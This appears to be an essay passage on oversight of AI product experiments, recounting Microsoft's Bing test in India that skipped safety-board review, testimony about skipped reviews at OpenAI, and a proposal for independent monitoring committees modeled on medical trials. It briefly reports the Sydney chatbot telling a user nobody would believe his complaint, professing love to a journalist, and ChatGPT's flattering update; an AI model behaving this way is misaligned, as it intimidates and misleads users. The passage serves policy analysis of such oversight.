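In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint approval body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before their first release, "well ahead of regulation." GPT-4 was one of the models that went through this process (Microsoft, 2023).

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, gave a different account to The New York Times (republished by the NZ Herald). He had heard that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

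Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and the board's predecessor had reviewed and approved GPT-4 before its first release in early 2023. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied to the critics only in general terms, saying the company was proud of its safety record.

Microsoft reversed itself after the article appeared. Shaw confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the admission in a letter to Sam Altman that August. They asked for a list of every occasion on which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety review, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto (Warren and Trahan,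 2024).

The test's effect on users is less clear. Fortune (2023) described a man in India who complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that the chatbot, then called Sydney, had become rude. When he threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would believe him. But Semafor reported Microsoft's statement that it had been testing chat features in India with earlier models since late 2020, so this reply may not have come from GPT-4.

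After the new Bing, launched in February 2023, told a journalist that it loved him, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such problems would be impossible to discover in the lab. He may have been right, but a user had reported similar behavior more than two months earlier. Microsoft had exposed people to the risk of a live test without making good use of their reports. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing the chatbot into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

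The same safety board came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department said a new model didn't need to go to the board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model to the board, according to AI Directory. Her testimony is one side of a bitter dispute, but if it is accurate, the review happened only because she checked.

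Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, though by Murati's account it did get one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert the lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, testified that if the review was skipped, OpenAI's board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe (reported by Piedmont Exedra). His point is sound whether or not the review was skipped. If a company judges a skipped review by whether anyone was hurt, it will learn to skip reviews, because most unreviewed changes do no harm.

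### What review costs

Review can hurt users by delaying a fix. OpenAI began reducing ChatGPT's flattery within two days of completing the April 2025 rollout. If approval had taken 30 days, as it can under Article 60, people would have had the flattering version for another month. At Cursor's pace, the company could go through 144 checkpoints of Composer in the 30 days it waited for a decision on the first. A company should therefore never need approval to end an experiment or restore a version it has already reviewed.

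Developers also argue that review comes too early to be informed. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He is right that some problems appear only in use. This is a good argument for testing on people at some stage, but not for letting the team that built the product decide when.

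A more serious objection is that companies will avoid whatever the rules call an experiment. They can release a change to everyone, or run the test and keep the results secret. Either way, users bear the same risk and the public learns less. The remedy is to base the need for review on what a change might do to people, whether or not there is a control group. For example, a company would need approval to give its system a warmer personality, whether it tested the change or released it to everyone, but not to change the font.

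Self-review is faster, and insiders understand the product better than an outside committee would. But their salaries, shares and colleagues depend on the launch. When the evidence is unclear, as it was when OpenAI's testers said the April update felt off, even honest people who want to release a product will tend to interpret it in the product's favor.

Outside review isn't a complete answer either. The University of Zurich's ethics committee told the Reddit researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, and they did neither. Cornell's review board decided that it wasn't responsible for reviewing Facebook's experiment. A reviewer needs to know about the experiment, have authority over it and be able to see what happens after it starts.

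### Boards that can stop a trial

Large medical trials often have a data monitoring committee as a second safeguard, separate from the board that approves them. The committee, usually doctors and a statistician with no stake in the result, reviews the data while the trial is still running. Its members can see how each group of patients is doing, which the company and the doctors treating the patients normally can't.

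In 2006 the drug company Pfizer was testing torcetrapib on about 15,000 people. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, the effect that had made it promising. But the committee monitoring the trial counted 82 deaths among people taking the drug and 51 in the control group. If the drug made no difference to deaths, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in 100. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer immediately ended the trial and gave up the drug, on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

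The committee had no legal power to end the trial and, like OpenAI's advisory group, could only make recommendations. But Pfizer would have found them very hard to ignore, because the committee was independent, had written rules for stopping, and was the only group that had seen how many patients had died in each arm. American regulations require such a committee for emergency research on patients who can't consent, such as unconscious people. The same reasoning would support one for experiments on chatbot users who haven't been asked for consent.

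A committee that meets every few months would be far too slow for a week-long test. It could instead approve the stopping rules in advance, let software halt the test when a limit is crossed, and meet the same day if something unexpected happens. It should review only experiments that could plausibly cause serious harm, because reviewing every test at Bing, for example, would mean reviewing 40 a day.

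The committee would also have to work with small numbers. Suppose that both arms are the same size and the committee looks at the results after 20 serious incidents. If the versions are equally safe, each incident is as likely to come from one arm as the other, and 15 or more will come from the treatment arm about 2% of the time. The committee could reasonably stop the test at 15. But if the new version doubles the risk, each incident has a two-thirds chance of coming from the treatment arm, and the count will reach 15 only about 30% of the time, so the rule would usually miss the danger.

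The committee needs to count the incidents and also read the conversations behind them. If a chatbot encouraged users to stop taking their medication, three such replies are reason enough to end the experiment, whatever the statistics show. A chatbot committee would learn more from individual cases than a medical one, which can seldom tell from a single death whether the drug caused it.

No committee could have stopped the Indian test of Bing without knowing about it. Medical researchers had a similar problem with trials unknown outside the company, and since 2005 leading journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. This works because drug companies want to publish. Chatbot companies seldom need to publish an A/B test, so a requirement to register risky tests would have to come from a law, such as Article 60 of the EU AI Act, or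 from a contract like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Either would need a penalty for failing to register.
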